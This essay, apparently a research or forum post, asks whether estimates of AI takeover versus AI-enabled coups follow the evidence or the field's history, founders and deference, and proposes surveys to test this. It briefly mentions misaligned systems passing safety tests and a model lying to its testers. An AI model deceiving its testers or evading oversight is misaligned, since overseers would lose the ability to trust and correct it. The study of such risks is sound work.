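An estimate of AI takeover should depend on which events occurred, because some of them are evidence, but not on the order in which the forecaster heard about them. The urn also shows how a whole field could go wrong without any effect of order in Page's sense. Suppose a field begins with nine people who worry about takeover and one who worries about coups, every newcomer adopts the view of a random existing member, and nobody weighs any evidence. On average, 90% of the field will worry about takeover however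 many people join. If the founders' numbers had been reversed, the average would be 10%.

For AI risk, the useful question is whether today's estimates would be the same if people had noticed the risk of coups before the risk of misaligned AI, and had ended up with the same evidence.

### Evidence in any order

An ideal Bayesian reaches the same estimate whatever order the evidence arrives in. Suppose a forecaster gives AI takeover a 20% probability, or odds of 1:4. She then learns of a failed safety test that is twice as likely if a takeover is coming, and of an alignment result that is half as likely if one is coming. Her odds go from 1:4 to 1:2 and back to 1:4. If she learns of the alignment result first, they go from 1:4 to 1:8 and back to 1:4. One item can change how much weight she should give the other, as when two articles describe the same test, but their combined effect is the same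 in either order. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) contrasts this with the human mind, which is very sensitive to the order in which it is primed.

People can break the rule in opposite directions. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* describes a dogmatist who dismisses any evidence against what he already believes. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, he sides with whichever he happened to consult first.

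Someone who defers to other people one at a time can give too much weight to the last of them. Suppose the forecaster, at 20%, meets a colleague at 40% and moves halfway, to 30%. She then meets another at 10% and moves halfway, back to 20%. If she had met them in the other order, she would have moved to 15% and then to 27.5%. *The commutativity of evidence*, a paper on disagreement between peers, argues that this is a problem for the view that people should adjust towards each peer they disagree with, because adjusting to them in turn makes the result depend on who came first. She could avoid the problem by averaging all three figures at once, which gives about 23%.

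Kelly is more interested in a subtler habit than dismissing contrary evidence. Most people examine evidence against their beliefs more closely and look for other explanations of it. This is often sensible, and scientists do the same with results that don't fit an accepted theory. But people then come up with many rival explanations for evidence against a belief, while they tend to take evidence for it at face value. Two people who saw the same data in a different order may therefore end up aware of different hypotheses, and each may be justified in a different conclusion. Kelly accepts that this is a kind of path dependence but doubts that it makes their beliefs unreasonable. However, he thinks that people who learn about the habit should become less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from it, because they now have some idea which way their evidence is skewed.

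This could apply to AI takeover. Researchers spent years working out how a misaligned system might pass its safety tests before anyone wrote a long report on AI-enabled coups. When a model lies to its testers, a specialist can already explain the lie with a takeover story, and may not ask whether an executive secretly caused it. But people also developed detailed objections to the takeover story during those years, so it isn't obvious that relying on the available evidence leads specialists to overestimate the risk.

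A forecaster can also become aware of a risk before or after she sees the evidence. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that the order may affect people's conclusions if they express their beliefs as ranges of probabilities, and finds this hard to accept. The same problem can arise with single numbers. Suppose our forecaster's list has only takeover (20%) and no catastrophe (80%). When she hears about coups, she gives them 10% and scales everything else down. She then sees evidence that is twice as likely if a takeover is coming as if not, and ends up with about 30.5% for takeover and 8.5% for coups. If she had seen the evidence first and then given coups the same 10%, she would have ended up with 30% and 10%. The difference disappears if she bases her probability for coups on everything she knows when she hears about them.

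### Evidence, founders and skills

AI takeover may get so much weight because the evidence supports it. Ord argues that building something more intelligent than humanity puts human control at risk, and 80,000 Hours believes recent incidents support such arguments. If both are right, takeover would deserve a high estimate no matter who thought of it first.

Another explanation is that the field began by focusing on misaligned superintelligence, and later members adopted the weight its founders gave to each risk. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, dates the beginning of formal work on AI existential safety to the 2000s. The inherited weighting would resemble the founder effect in genetics, in which a population descended from a few individuals keeps their traits, useful or not. Arthur described a similar effect in competition between technologies,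 in a passage that the blog Snarkmarket quotes.

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) gives the best evidence for this explanation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a catastrophe is likely because of the alignment problem and because AI will probably improve in one sudden jump. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace later dropped the assumption of a jump but kept the focus on alignment. They argued that misaligned AI could stop human values from shaping the future even if progress was gradual. The extended summary of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* describes the jump as crucial to Bostrom's argument, so Christiano and Grace kept his conclusion after dropping one of its main supports.

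Kelly discusses this pattern in individuals, where someone picks up a view early and years later still holds it for entirely different reasons. How she came to the view may still matter, since she may have found the new reasons because she already held it. The same could happen to a whole field. One newcomer to AI safety suggested that people had entered the field because of the original arguments and then come to disagree with them. If so, those people would still have been working on alignment and would have had a strong incentive to look for a better argument for it.

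On the other hand, an argument that works without a sudden jump needs one fewer assumption, which is normally an improvement. The founders had also considered human power grabs, which Karnofsky discussed in 2016 and Dafoe in 2018. Since researchers had noticed both risks early, if early history shaped the estimates, it probably did so through the order in which they studied the risks in detail.

The third explanation, comparative advantage, is about how people divide their effort. Suppose a machine learning engineer could prevent six units of harm a year by working on takeover, or three by working on coups. A constitutional lawyer could prevent one unit by working on takeover, or two by working on coups. The engineer is better at both jobs, but together they prevent the most harm, eight units a year, if she works on takeover and the lawyer works on coups. A field made up mostly of engineers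 should therefore work mostly on takeover, even if all its members think coups are just as likely.

People do reason like this. One respondent at the February summit would have left more of the work on bioterrorism to national security agencies, and MacAskill chose problems partly because they suit a philosopher.

The field may have so many engineers because its founders recruited them, and retraining an engineer as a constitutional lawyer is hard. The division of effort would then be path-dependent but still the best use of the people available, and it wouldn't give any of them a reason to think takeover more likely.

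Effort also tends to even out between takeover and coups. Page describes a version of the urn in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Whatever the early draws, the urn ends up close to half maroon and half brown. People who look for neglected problems have a similar effect, because the more work takeover gets, the more attractive work on coups becomes to the next person. An early imbalance in effort should shrink, though not necessarily to the right level. Estimates have no similar balancing effect when people copy them from each other.

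### What each explanation predicts

| What to look at | The evidence supports the weight | Later members inherited the weight | The field has a comparative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover level | Moves with news about alignment and AI progress; falls by a point or two at most when coups join the list | Stays near the early figures whatever the news | No prediction |
| Total risk | Rises by whatever part of the new risk no earlier category covered | Rises by nearly the whole of each new risk, because nobody reopens the old figures | No prediction |
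| Veterans and newcomers | Similar estimates once both know the same evidence | Similar if newcomers copy veterans; different if people keep the view that was common when they joined | Similar estimates, but different work if their skills differ |
| Probability and effort | Effort follows probability, adjusted for harm and neglect | Effort and estimates both lean towards takeover | Effort leans towards takeover more than the estimates do |

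More than one column could apply at once. For example, a forecaster might inherit a takeover estimate that the evidence happens to support, and then work on takeover because she is an engineer.

The prediction about the gap between probability and effort looks like the easiest to check. Davidson puts AI-enabled coups and AI takeover at about 10% each, while MacAskill guesses that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much effort as extreme power concentration. Comparative advantage could explain this gap, but so could a delay in hiring, if the field only recently came to worry about coups. The gap should close over a few years if the cause is the hiring delay, and persist if it is comparative advantage.

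### "Takeover did not fall, so the estimates are path-dependent"

This inference is tempting, and it has three premises:

1. Estimates of AI takeover did not fall when people began to worry about human power grabs.
2. They would have fallen if forecasters had been following the evidence.
3. If forecasters weren't following the evidence, the order in which they noticed the risks explains their estimates.

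The published record doesn't establish premise 1, because no forecaster who published figures at two dates gave a separate figure for power grabs. But Ord and MacAskill, at least, seem to have kept their estimates of AI takeover roughly the same, so the rest of the argument is worth checking.

Premise 2 is usually false. A forecaster who takes the probability for coups from "no catastrophe" or "other" has no reason to lower their estimate of AI takeover, except by the percentage point or two that accounts for coups that might prevent a takeover.

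Suppose one forecaster notices takeover first and gives it 20%. When she later notices coups, she gives them 10% and lowers "no catastrophe" by the same amount. Another forecaster notices coups first and gives them 10%, then gives takeover 20%, again lowering only "no catastrophe". Both end up with 20% for takeover, 10% for coups and 70% for neither. Neither lowered her first estimate, and the order made no difference.

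Now suppose each of them instead scales down her first estimate to make room for the new risk. The one who started with takeover ends up with 18% for takeover and 10% for coups. The one who started with coups ends up with 20% and 8%. The order matters here because each gives the newer risk its full figure and shrinks the older one. They could fix this by taking the old estimate into account when choosing the new one. But in this example, the estimates free of path dependence are the ones that never changed.

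Premise 3 is also doubtful. A forecaster can fail to follow the evidence because she rounds to the nearest 10% or hasn't thought about the question since 2021. Her takeover estimate can also stay at 20% because good news about alignment offset faster AI progress, in which case she was following the evidence.

A fall in estimates of AI takeover wouldn't prove that forecasters had overcome path dependence, either. They could have lowered their estimates because of good news about alignment rather than concern about coups.

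Estimates of takeover could also fall because of a new fashion. Suppose a forecaster reads three reports on coups in a month, hears her colleagues talk about little else, and cuts her estimate of takeover from 20% to 12%. Her estimate still depends on history, but on the last month's rather than the founders'. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* similarly distinguishes processes in which early conditions keep mattering from those in which recent history matters. Hutchinson suspected that she was partly following such a trend when she moved towards the newer risks.

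The effect of a fashion should wear off, which makes it possible to detect. If the forecaster raised her estimate from 12% back to 20% after the Hugging Face attack, even though she agreed that the attack was only weak evidence about takeover, then her estimate probably depended on what people around her were discussing.

### How little pure addition proves

Pure addition is only weak evidence that forecasters inherited their estimates. This example uses invented numbers and excludes comparative advantage, which makes no prediction about estimates. The other two explanations start out equally likely. Pure addition would appear among 80% of forecasters with inherited estimates and 60% of those who follow the evidence. The remaining 40% of those who follow the evidence would take the probability of coups out of "other" or change their takeover estimate for some good reason. With these numbers,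 observing pure addition would raise the probability of inherited estimates from 50% to about 57%.

The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 4 to 3 in favour of inheritance. Seeing one forecaster add coups on top would therefore raise the probability of inheritance from 50% to 57%, or from 30% to about 36%. Seeing a forecaster do anything else would be slightly more informative, with a ratio of 20/40, and would lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

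More forecasters would help if their estimates were independent. With the same invented figures, 16 cases of pure addition out of 20 would give a ratio of about 6 to 1 and raise the 50% to 86%. But forecasters in this field read each other's numbers, and 20 people who took their estimates from the same essay are closer to one case than to 20.

A single observation of the right kind could provide as much evidence. Suppose everybody agrees that a major new alignment result should lower estimates of takeover. Suppose also that only 10% of people who follow the evidence leave their estimate unchanged, perhaps because they round, while 60% of people with inherited estimates do. One unchanged estimate would then favor inheritance by a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1. The response of takeover estimates to news about takeover is a much better test of path dependence than their response to news about coups.

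### What a better test would look like

Anyone designing such a test would first have to define the categories, including which one covers AI rule behind a human figurehead, and ask for explicit estimates for "other" and "no catastrophe".

They should then survey the same people twice. After the first survey, half could read a detailed argument that AI could enable coups, while the rest read something equally long on an unrelated subject. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the coup material from that of anything else that happened between surveys, such as a new model or an incident.

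Comparing people by the year they entered the field would test inheritance more directly. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* explains the underlying principle that a Bayesian's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If she is at 20%, she can expect a report to move her to 30% or 10% with equal probability, but she can't know that it will move her to 30%, because then she should already be at 30%. Real opinions often violate this principle, since we can predict how people's views will develop from where they live, whom they know and where they work.

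Suppose we could predict that a student who joined an alignment group in 2018 would come to estimate a 30% chance of AI takeover, and that one who joined a governance group in 2025 would estimate 10%. Something other than the evidence would probably be influencing at least one of them. But the groups may also know different things, which researchers could check by giving both the same material and asking again. Or people who joined in 2018 may have joined because they were already worried, and checking that would require a record of what each person believed on arrival. Matching estimates wouldn't rule out path dependence either, because newcomers might be copying veterans.

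Any survey could easily randomise the order of the categories, so that half of the respondents estimate takeover first and half estimate power grabs first. This would only measure the effect of order over a few minutes, whereas the concern is about order over two decades. Researchers could imitate that longer process more closely by recruiting people who know little about either risk, giving half of them the case for takeover and the other half the case for coups, swapping the material a month later, and then asking everyone the same questions. If the two groups gave the same estimates, the order in which they learned about the risks would have made no difference, at least over a month.

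That experiment would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the answers had a standard deviation of 20 points. The February summit survey had only 59 respondents.

The existing work on deference is mostly about AI timelines, or forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people who haven't formed their own view to say whose they are using, and suggests that the same habit would probably help discussions of p(doom). It also invited readers to take a survey on deference, which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related site LessWrong answered in October 2022. Respondents most often said that they relied on their own judgement or deferred to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Each of these answers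 was at least twice as common as deferring to anyone else.

The respondents were volunteers, and some may have claimed to think for themselves because it sounds better. They also ranked the people they deferred to without saying how much weight they gave each one. Still, if people deferred in the same way about takeover, a large share of the field's estimates would repeat those of a few people.

A commenter on *Broad Timelines* said they try to avoid "deference cascades", in which people defer to estimates that were themselves based on deference. The commenter usually states probabilities closer to what they would believe without deferring, although they find the two hard to separate because their views come from talking to many people. A survey could ask people for their probabilities of takeover and of power grabs, each with and without deferring. If the takeover estimates were much lower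 without deferring, and the power grab estimates were about the same either way, deference would be keeping the takeover estimate up.
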